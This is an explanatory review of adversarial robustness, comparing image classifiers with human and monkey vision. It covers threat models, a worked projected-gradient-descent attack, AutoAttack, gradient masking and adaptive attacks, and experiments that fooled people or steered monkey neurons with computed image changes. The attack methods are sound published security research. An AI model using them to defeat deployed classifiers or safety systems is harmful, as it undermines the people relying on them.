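# Adversarial robustness in machines and in people

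## What is an adversarial input, and what would count as human-level robustness?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a system to keep giving correct answers when somebody designs its inputs to cause errors. Most of the research is on machine learning, and much of it is on image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. People are the standard of comparison. They usually notice nothing odd about the pictures that fool a classifier, which suggests that a system able to resist such inputs already exists.

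The standard example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave it to GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time, which labelled it correctly. They then moved each colour value up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can hold, choosing whichever direction would increase the network's error. The two pictures look the same to a person, but according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

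### Threat models and budgets

An adversarial input is an input that somebody has designed to make a system give a wrong answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, warn against the common requirements that the change be invisible and that the machine's answer differ from a person's. Either requirement would rule out adversarial inputs for people by definition, because a change that alters someone's answer has altered what they perceive, and human judgement cannot differ from itself. The definition also covers inputs that do not start from anything recognisable. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, distinguish slightly altered versions of real inputs from "fooling" inputs, such as a patch of static that a classifier labels as a dog.

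Every test of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, is allowed to change and is trying to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target, including its gradients, which measure how much the model's error would rise or fall with a small change to each part of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can observe only the target's outputs. The attacker may aim for any wrong answer or for one particular wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) includes this distinction in its glossary.

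The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated norm. Under the max norm, the budget limits the change to any single colour value. Under the Euclidean norm, it limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. On CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the usual max-norm budget is 8/255, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

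The Euclidean norm and the max norm permit different changes to an image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, and turning one pixel from black to white gives 1.73. A Euclidean budget of 1.74 therefore allows either a faint change across the whole image or one conspicuous dot, while a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows only the faint change. Neither norm models human perception perfectly, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, acknowledges, but both are useful because they make the threat model explicit.

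For images, the norm budget stands in for the condition that the picture should still show the same thing, but text has no equivalent. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that any text might draw a harmful answer from a language model, so researchers almost always let the attacker type anything, which makes attacks and defences much harder to compare. They add that even for images, a norm budget was a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness.

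### One attack, step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $S$ the set of changes within the budget, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters that keep the average of this worst-case loss low.

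Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

The step moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it.

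A two-pixel "image" is enough to show the arithmetic. The pixels are (0.50, 0.60), and the classifier computes the score $s = 4x_1 - 3x_2$ and answers "horse" whenever $s$ is positive. Here the score is 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the answer is "horse", which we assume is correct. With the loss $\log(1+e^{-s})$, the gradient here is about (−1.80, +1.35), so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second both raise the loss. We use a step size of 0.02 and a max-norm budget of 0.03.

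- Step one leads to (0.48, 0.62), where the score is 0.06.
- Step two leads to (0.46, 0.64). Each pixel is now 0.04 from its start, so the projection moves them back to (0.47, 0.63). The score is 1.88 − 1.89 = −0.01, and the classifier no longer answers "horse".

The attack lowered the score by 0.21, which is the budget times the sum of the two weights' sizes. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with $n$ input values and weights of average size $m$, an attacker can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the budget, so the possible shift grows with the number of pixels. With 3,072 values instead of two, and weights of the same average size, a budget of 0.03 would shift the score by more than 320. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects cancel on average.

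Adversarial training runs such an attack on the training images as the model learns and updates the parameters using the attacked versions. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten PGD steps of 2/255 each on CIFAR-10. They estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

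### Measuring robustness, and mismeasuring it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within the budget. Strictly, an input counts only if no allowed change causes an error. Testers can't try every change, so in practice they count an input if the attacks they try all fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that every score obtained this way is an upper bound, which a better attack can lower but not raise.

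Researchers usually test robustness with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence.

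One reason for inflated scores is gradient masking, a fault in testing where a defence looks strong because its gradients mislead the attack. For example, multiplying both weights of the two-pixel classifier by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged but raises the score of the horse image from 0.2 to 200. The gradient of the loss shrinks to about $10^{-83}$, which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so the image doesn't change and the tester records a success for the defence. Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients had vanished almost everywhere. Dividing the model's outputs by a constant gave a much more accurate measure of its robustness.

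The remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires that the attacker build it after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got round thirteen published defences this way, although the defences' own inventors had also tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the work. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a defence that combines several noisy resolutions of each image. They measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 61.8 per cent under AutoAttack and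 about 11 per cent under their adaptive attacks with the same budget.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the input on one system and tries it on another, which requires less knowledge of the target than a white-box attack. Transfer attacks often work, but less well. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46 per cent accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64 per cent against transfer attacks, so at least 18 points of its apparent robustness came from the attacker's limited knowledge of the network. This matters here because a transfer attack is the only kind that anyone can now mount against a person.

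### Three standards of human-level robustness

Researchers who compare machines with people have measured at least three different things under much the same name.

Under the *label standard*, a machine is as robust as people if it labels attacked inputs as well as they do. Bartoldson and colleagues applied this standard to CIFAR-10. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had defeated their best classifier. The team assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right, which put average human accuracy at 90.46 per cent, compared with 73.71 per cent for the classifier. But the attacks were aimed at the classifier, so the human figure measures how often the right class is still visible in the image, not how well people would do if somebody attacked them, as Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote.

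Under the *sensitivity standard*, each system faces the best attack against itself, at the same budget, and the experimenter compares how far each one's response moves. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, came closest to this, with monkeys. They recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition, and fitted a network to the recordings. They computed attacks on that network and showed the resulting images to the animal. They measured each neuron's sensitivity as its largest change in response divided by the ordinary spread of its responses to clean images. The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than the units of adversarially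 trained ones. The comparison is biased in the neurons' favour, because the attacks on them were computed through an imperfect model while the attacks on the networks were white-box. It also covers only single neurons, not the monkey's choices.

The *mistake standard* requires that the machine make no mistakes that no person would make, regardless of budget. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) use a version of it for the board game Go in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The standard suits tasks where nobody can say what a "small" change to the input would be.

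Adversarially trained image classifiers seem to meet one of these standards and fail another. The networks that Guo and colleagues tested met the sensitivity standard at the level of single units, with monkeys standing in for people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used controversial stimuli to test other networks trained in the same general way. Controversial stimuli are inputs optimised to make two models confidently disagree, which people then judge. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two classifiers would label differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. Each of the four classifiers matched people only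 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

The second range is only weak evidence against the classifiers, because exactly one of the two rivals must agree with the person on every picture, so the average over all four classifiers has to be close to 50 per cent. It does show that people didn't side with any one classifier much more than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. So these networks resist small changes fairly well but still put pictures into classes that most people reject, which is a failure by the mistake standard.

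### Why a fair comparison is hard

The largest obstacle is that an attacker can compute gradients through a network, but nobody can compute them through a person. Guo and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much vulnerability this hides. They refitted their model of the monkey's neurons after each day's recordings, and the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. The effect grew because refitting the model improved the attack, not because the neurons had become weaker, and the attack was still improving when the experiment ended.

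People also take in pictures differently from classifiers. A classifier receives every pixel at the same resolution. The human eye, as Elsayed and colleagues describe it, resolves fine detail only in about the central five degrees of the visual field and moves around the scene to compensate. A perturbation that depends on fine detail near the edge of a picture will have no effect on someone staring at the middle. Someone with unlimited time can look again at whatever seems doubtful. To deal with these differences, Elsayed and colleagues flashed pictures for about 63 milliseconds and blurred the models' inputs as the retina would. But a flash also takes away much of what people ordinarily use to get the answer right, so neither short nor long viewing is a neutral choice.

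Ordinary differences in procedure can also skew the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what shows on a given occasion. People in experiments often get instructions and practice trials that models don't, which understates the models' competence. Lepori and Firestone describe a bias in the other direction, which arises because people perceive more than they can report, so asking them to describe a stimulus may miss what they have perceived. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) made conditions more equal in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, a previously observed difference between people and machines in object recognition disappeared.

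Measuring robustness also requires a standard for the correct answer. For some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, the answer doesn't depend on what people think. The correct answer for a doctored photograph is harder to establish, because the image is no longer a photograph of any real object. If the human answer defines the correct one, people cannot be wrong, so they are perfectly robust by definition.

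Elsayed and colleagues avoid the circle by keeping the label that people gave to the clean picture, on the assumption that a small change leaves the true class alone. People can then make mistakes. But the assumption sometimes fails. Bartoldson and colleagues show an attacked picture of a horse that people no longer call a horse, and they judged that 727 of their 2,629 images had stopped showing the labelled class recognisably. These are invalid adversarial images, and a classifier that "errs" on one may be giving the sensible answer. The human score on such a test thus depends partly on which labelling rule the experimenter picks. (Go is free of the difficulty, since the rules settle who has won.)

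### Are people a proof that robustness is possible?

The case for treating them as one rests on an analogy with object recognition. Elsayed and colleagues recall that before anyone had built a working object recogniser, researchers thought it possible because the brain recognises objects. Likewise, if the brain can resist a class of attacks, then some mechanism for resisting them exists and engineers can look for it. There is strong everyday evidence of such resistance. People with time to look are unaffected by nearly all the small perturbations that make a standard classifier fail, and classifiers have not caught up after a decade of work on defences. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision", but immediately qualify this to the narrower claim that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people.

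The case against rests on that qualification. People have been observed to withstand attacks computed on machines, but that is a transfer test, and the network of Mądry and colleagues also looked much sturdier under transfer than under white-box attack. Nobody has run the white-box test on a person. People also make visual errors, and Wiyatno and colleagues liken adversarial inputs to perceptual illusions, which people made by hand without gradients. But Elsayed and colleagues had noted a year earlier that illusions generally do not resemble small changes to natural images, so illusions do not settle the question either.

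People are therefore good evidence that a system can ignore the attacks that work on present classifiers, but not yet that it can withstand an attacker who has its gradients, which is the test researchers set for machines. Guo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why perception seems so steady when the neurons they studied are so sensitive. Either primate object recognition is not robust after all, and nobody has attacked it well enough to find out, or some later stage of the brain corrects the errors. If there is such a stage, engineers could try to copy it. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that if the brain can instead be fooled in the same way as machines, security research should perhaps focus less on making models robust and more on building systems that stay secure even though some of their parts are not.

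## Can human vision be fooled by small, computed changes to an image?

Nobody can compute gradients through a person, so researchers compute the changes on neural networks and show the altered images to people. Attacks computed on ordinary classifiers have had real but small effects on people. Attacks computed on adversarially trained networks have changed what most people report seeing, but they altered the images enough that it is debatable whether anybody was fooled.

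### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues used photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. They altered each photograph so that ten classifiers would all label it as the other class in its pair, because an attack that works on many networks is more likely to also work on a system outside the set. The max-norm budget was 32 on the 255-step scale, four times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. People could see the changes, but the researchers judged that anyone with time to look would still name the original class.

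Thirty-eight people took part. On each trial they saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each, and pressed one of two buttons. The patterns, called masks, cut short the brain's processing of the picture. The brief display made people err even on clean pictures, so a small additional effect could show up in the error rate. It also left little time for signals to travel back from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones, a kind of feedback the classifiers lacked.

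An attack might cause errors just by making the picture worse. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture's contents. On two classifiers not used to compute the attack, the aligned perturbations succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time, while flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of the answers. Most people also did worse with the aligned version (22 of 35 participants for cats and dogs, 23 of 32 for vegetables, and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes). The average difference was statistically clear for the first two pairs and borderline for the third.

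The researchers also tested whether the perturbation pulls people towards a particular class. They altered a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, towards "dog" or "cat", using a slightly larger budget of 40, and made people choose between the two wrong answers. People picked the targeted answer more than half the time in all three groups, but the effect was reliable only when they answered quickly.

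All seven of these researchers later joined a larger team, whose paper *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the effect. Its first experiment appears to use the same data, since the numbers of participants match in total and for each pair. Aligned perturbations raised the error rate by four to nine percentage points compared with flipped ones. Cohen's d, which divides an average effect by its spread across the measurements, was 0.66, conventionally considered medium-sized.

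The evidence that extra time protects people was weak. Elsayed and colleagues relied on their own inspection of the pictures and on an email survey in which 13 people looked at one altered picture of a spider. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time with the cats and dogs. They made errors 13.5 per cent of the time with aligned perturbations and 8.9 per cent with the control, so most answers were right but the attack still had some effect. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that changes this large may partly work by covering up the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. A flipped perturbation doesn't rule this out, because it covers different parts of the picture. The aeroplane condition is better evidence that the perturbations add something, since an aeroplane has no cat features to cover up.

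### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can tell which error a machine will make. They told participants that a machine had given surprising names to some pictures and asked them to guess the names. The pictures came from other researchers, who had computed them to fool classifiers without considering human vision. Some were abstract patterns or television static that showed no object. Others were altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a doctored surface.

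In the first of eight experiments, participants chose between the machine's label and a label taken at random from another picture. They picked the machine's label 74 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of participants picked it more often than chance. For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who beat chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine on average. The table compares the two measures.

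| Pictures and task | Labels or pictures to choose from | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's second choice as alternative | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
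| Television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone guessing at random on 48 pictures would match the machine once on average, so anyone who matched it twice or more counted as agreeing with it. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that by this method a group of blindfolded participants would show 45 per cent agreement. None of the 335 real participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half of the pictures or more.

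People's agreement with the classifier also depended on the other labels on offer. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the abstract patterns, with four labels to choose from for each. When the other three labels were drawn at random from the original set, people chose the classifier's label 49.8 per cent of the time, where chance is 25 per cent. When the alternatives also suited the picture, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent. For a fluorescent orange curve that the classifier labelled a volcano, for example, these alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The classifier had chosen from a thousand labels with more than 99 per cent confidence. People were apparently using colour and rough shape to rule out labels, so a forced choice between two labels overstates how closely their perception matches the classifier's.

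Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this objection, so in one experiment they used the machine's second choice as the alternative. Dujmović and colleagues reply that a label given less than one per cent confidence by the machine may not be the one people find most plausible. They also found low and variable agreement between people and machines on pictures that fooled several networks, which suggests that an attack can transfer well between machines without making much sense to people.

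Zhou and Firestone interpreted their results fairly cautiously. They pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is a dog. A classifier can't express that difference, and neither can a participant who can only press one of two buttons. They also doubted that people could find the gibbon in the altered panda, because the eye may not register changes that small. Their results are therefore evidence that people can pick out some of the features behind a machine's mistakes, mostly in conspicuous patterns. Researchers needed a more sensitive test to find out whether subtle changes affect people.

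### Subtle changes and unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two copies of one photograph side by side, each with a different perturbation, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both copies showed the same object, so any consistent preference had to come from the perturbations. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant answered. The max-norm limits on the perturbations were 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 255-step scale. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 online participants.

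In one experiment, the researchers altered two copies of a cat photograph so that one looked more cat-like to the networks and the other less. Judging which copy looks more like a cat is a natural task, but people might simply have preferred the sharper picture. In another experiment, the photograph showed something other than a cat. One copy carried a perturbation towards "cat" and the other carried its mirror image, so the two perturbations were equally strong. The perturbations towards "cat" looked more distorted than the mirrored ones, but a follow-up found that people weren't choosing on that basis.

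The remaining experiment used one copy altered towards "cat" and another altered towards "truck". Participants judged which looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their choices shifted with the question, so they can't have been picking whichever copy looked clearer or stranger. But some questions were close to nonsense, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. Still, sharpness, distortion or confusion about the task can't easily explain all three results.

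In each experiment, people chose the copy that the networks favoured roughly 53 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The preference grew with the budget but was already reliable at a budget of 2, where the effect was small (Cohen's d between 0.18 and 0.20). In the cat-and-truck experiment at that budget, people gave the predicted answer 52 per cent of the time, while a network that had played no part in computing the changes gave it 85.3 per cent of the time. Some participants were probably not paying attention, which would pull the average towards 50 per cent, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

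When the researchers showed altered photographs one at a time and asked for the class, participants still made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation budget of 16. The perturbations slightly shifted how people compared two nearly identical pictures, a much smaller effect than making someone mistake an omelette for a cat.

How strongly the altered images influenced people depended on which network computed the changes. Veerabadran and colleagues altered copies of the same photograph using a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the whole picture, and a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. They then asked people which copy looked more like the target class. People tended to choose the self-attention network's version (Cohen's d = 0.91). The self-attention network's perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely.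 These results suggest that a better choice of network might produce much stronger attacks on people.

### Attacking neurons in a monkey

Guo and colleagues used a network fitted to the same neurons they were attacking, at 21 sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex. Each of the six daily sessions lasted about five hours, and the monkey saw each picture at least twice, for a tenth of a second each time. For every site and picture, they computed one change meant to raise the site's firing rate and another meant to lower it, and kept the one with the larger predicted effect.

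Written out, their normalised measure of sensitivity is:

$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big|\,r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\,\big|\Big]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to picture $x$, $\delta$ is a change within the Euclidean budget $\epsilon$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many clean pictures. A score of 1 means that the worst allowed change moves the response by $\sigma_i$. Neurons' responses are measured in spikes per second and artificial units' responses in arbitrary numbers, so dividing by $\sigma_i$ removes the difference in scale.

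The standard network was ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Its units' responses changed by more than ten standard deviations on average, about ten times as much as the neurons' responses.

The neurons' score is a lower bound because the attacks on them came from an imperfect model. For each artificial unit, by contrast, the researchers kept the best of 100 white-box attacks from different random starting points. Averaging also lowered the neurons' score, because responses that moved opposite to the prediction counted as negative. Better attacks on the neurons could therefore only reduce their advantage over the standard network and increase their slight disadvantage against the adversarially trained ones.

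The neurons' responses shifted at a Euclidean budget of 1, which is less than it takes to turn a single pixel from black to white. Fifty people trying to spot changes of that size were right 51 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A budget of about 4 was enough, on average, to make a picture from a site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as pictures from its favourite category. At a budget of 10, altered pictures made the sites fire at 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their favourite category, although the altered pictures usually didn't look like that category.

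### Attacks designed with adversarially trained networks

Guo and colleagues had compared several networks as models of the monkey's neurons and found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the best. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks of this kind to compute image changes intended to fool people. The photographs showed nine kinds of animal and came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask afterwards, and then chose among nine buttons with no time limit.

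Changes computed on a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people at Euclidean budgets up to 30. But when the changes were computed on a version adversarially trained at a budget of 3, people reported a category other than the original about 90 per cent of the time at a budget of 30. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random choice. The effect was weaker but still present at much smaller budgets, with people choosing the target about 10 per cent of the time at a budget of 9.

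As a control, the researchers blended each photograph with a random picture of the target animal and scaled the change to fit the same budget. These blends had no effect at budgets up to 30 and reached 10 per cent only at 47. The changes computed with the network were therefore far more efficient than a faint overlay.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also compared people with a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start. They had computed the attack on the first network, so both people and the second network faced a transfer attack. People needed perturbations about twice as large to be disrupted as much. This is a modest advantage by the sensitivity standard, and it may be an overestimate. The second network shared its architecture and training method with the first, so the attack should transfer to it more easily than to a human brain.

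In a follow-up, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which made little difference. Elsayed and colleagues had suggested that people with time to look might resist attacks because feedback signals in the brain correct the first impression, or that they might remain highly vulnerable, but to attacks that networks without feedback couldn't supply. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's participants had up to a dozen times as long as Elsayed's, with no mask to interrupt them, and the attack still worked. Extra time for feedback evidently doesn't undo every attack, and a network without feedback can supply an effective one. But 800 milliseconds is still much less time than people can usually spend looking at a doubtful picture.

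### Did the attack fool people or change the picture?

Whether a budget of 30 is small or large depends on the comparison. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a change of 30 covers almost a quarter of the distance to an unrelated picture. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in each of these pictures, it would move every value by about 20 steps out of 255. Elsayed and colleagues allowed up to 32 steps, and Veerabadran and colleagues between 2 and 16. Reznik and colleagues selected their classifiers using the usual budget for testing on ImageNet, which is only 4 steps.

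Changes this large can add a new object to the picture. Guo and colleagues cite a demonstration by Tramèr, Behrmann and others (2020) that someone with a Euclidean budget above 20 can change people's answers by pasting in an object from another class, without using a model of vision. If somebody pastes a cat into a photograph of a dog and people then report a cat, they are not mistaken, so the result is an invalid adversarial image.

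One of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's own results suggests that this happened in at least some of their pictures. They also started from pure random noise and applied changes of the same size, and people chose the target animal 70 per cent of the time. Noise contains no animal for anyone to misperceive, so the perturbation itself must have supplied enough of one for people to choose it from a list of nine. (For some animals the results from noise were often unconvincing.)

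Most changes of this size, however, have no effect on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo estimate that human recognition withstands random perturbations up to a budget of 30, and their blending control had no effect there either. That control is rather weak, though, because a faint overlay of an entire photograph uses much of its budget on background, while a pasted object puts all of it where people will notice.

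Elsayed and colleagues used the judgement of a person with unlimited time to decide what an altered picture shows. This works for attacks that succeed only in a brief glimpse, but if an attack keeps working as viewing time grows, the same rule implies that the picture has changed class. The stable results between 100 and 800 milliseconds therefore make the attack more impressive but harder to call a deception. Elsayed and colleagues recognised this problem and wrote that fooling people without a time limit will require a better source of correct answers than human labels.

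At a budget of 30, many of the perturbations probably changed what the picture shows rather than fooling the viewer. The results are still useful for comparing people with machines by the sensitivity standard, which doesn't require a correct label. The clearest evidence that a perturbation can influence people while leaving the object intact comes from Veerabadran and colleagues' smaller budgets, where the effect was a few percentage points.

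### Finer control of neurons

More recently, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the activity of chosen sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex without affecting neighbouring sites (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*). They ran six experiments on three monkeys, usually with about ten sites at a time. On the first day they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted an adversarially trained network to those responses, and on the second day they showed the monkeys new photographs with computed changes.

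Activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about two and a half times as far as in unintended ones. In one example, a site that had fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for unaltered photographs averaged 514 for altered ones. The changes looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers. Their method limited side effects on other sites rather than the size of the image changes, so the results don't correspond to any fixed limit on that size.

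Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues also imitated how eyes move around a scene. They cut eight pieces from each of several smartphone photographs and showed each piece for about 180 milliseconds, with 20-millisecond gaps. The effect was 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 under the usual laboratory conditions. Eye movements therefore do not fully protect against an attacker who knows where the viewer will look next. The model predicted that no single perturbation would work across different pictures, so the attacker would need a new one for each glance.

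The model consistently overestimated how well the attack would control the monkey's neurons. To find out why, the researchers replaced the monkey with artificial units from the same network and repeated the fitting procedure. Even with as much data as ImageNet provides, the attack was only a fifth as precise as the fitted model predicted. Fitting errors alone could therefore cause a large loss of precision, and someone with a more accurate model could probably control the neurons better than anyone has so far.

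These experiments did not test what the monkeys perceived, or whether people would have noticed a change. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest that many different patterns of activity in the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to much the same perception. If so, an attacker could push neurons well outside their normal range without changing what the animal sees. That would help explain why perception seems so much more stable than the neurons it depends on.

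*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version as tools for controlling neurons. The researchers recorded from face-selective areas in two monkeys, and the two networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. They then used each network to make eleven versions of each of ten photographs, designed to raise or lower a recording site's firing in regular steps. In the first monkey, the correlation between the firing and the intended steps was 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The adversarially trained network tended to alter the contours of faces, while the standard one tended to alter textures such as hair and fur.

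Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by the same group, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*, as further evidence that adversarially trained networks give stronger control. A conference abstract, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, adds that the networks that failed tended to make very fine-grained changes, which affect neurons less. Some of these networks could still predict which pictures made by other networks would work.

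Some of the resistance that people showed in earlier tests may have come from a poor choice of network. Elsayed and colleagues computed their attacks on ordinarily trained networks. In Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's experiment, attacks computed on such a network had almost no effect on people, while attacks of the same size computed on an adversarially trained network changed most answers. Even the adversarially trained networks in these experiments were general models of vision, not fitted to a particular person. Reznik and colleagues note that individual observers may have weaknesses of their own that remain hidden because they are hard to target. Guo and colleagues proposed looking for these with the method they had used on neurons, which would mean showing a person altered pictures, refitting the model to that person's answers, and attacking again.

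## How far are image classifiers from human performance, and would more computing power close the gap?

On CIFAR-10, the best classifier gets about 74 per cent of the test pictures right when an attacker can change each one up to the usual limit. People would get roughly 90 per cent of the same attacked pictures right, according to an estimate with several weaknesses. Larger models and more training data raise the classifier's score, but so slowly that computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap.

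### Current scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one has been found. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier gets 94.78 per cent of the clean pictures right and none of the attacked ones. The network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the first to use adversarial training, scores 44.04 per cent. The best score passed 65 per cent in 2020 and 70 per cent in 2023, and in 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71 per cent. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed their classifier first on the leaderboard.

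MeanSparse, a modified version of the same classifier, scores 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, higher than the original. Bunzel (2026) therefore calls it the most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, a survey of 186 robust models. But a stronger attack that accounts for the operation MeanSparse adds to the network lowers its score to 73.10 per cent, slightly worse than the original. MeanSparse probably appeared more robust because AutoAttack was too weak a test.

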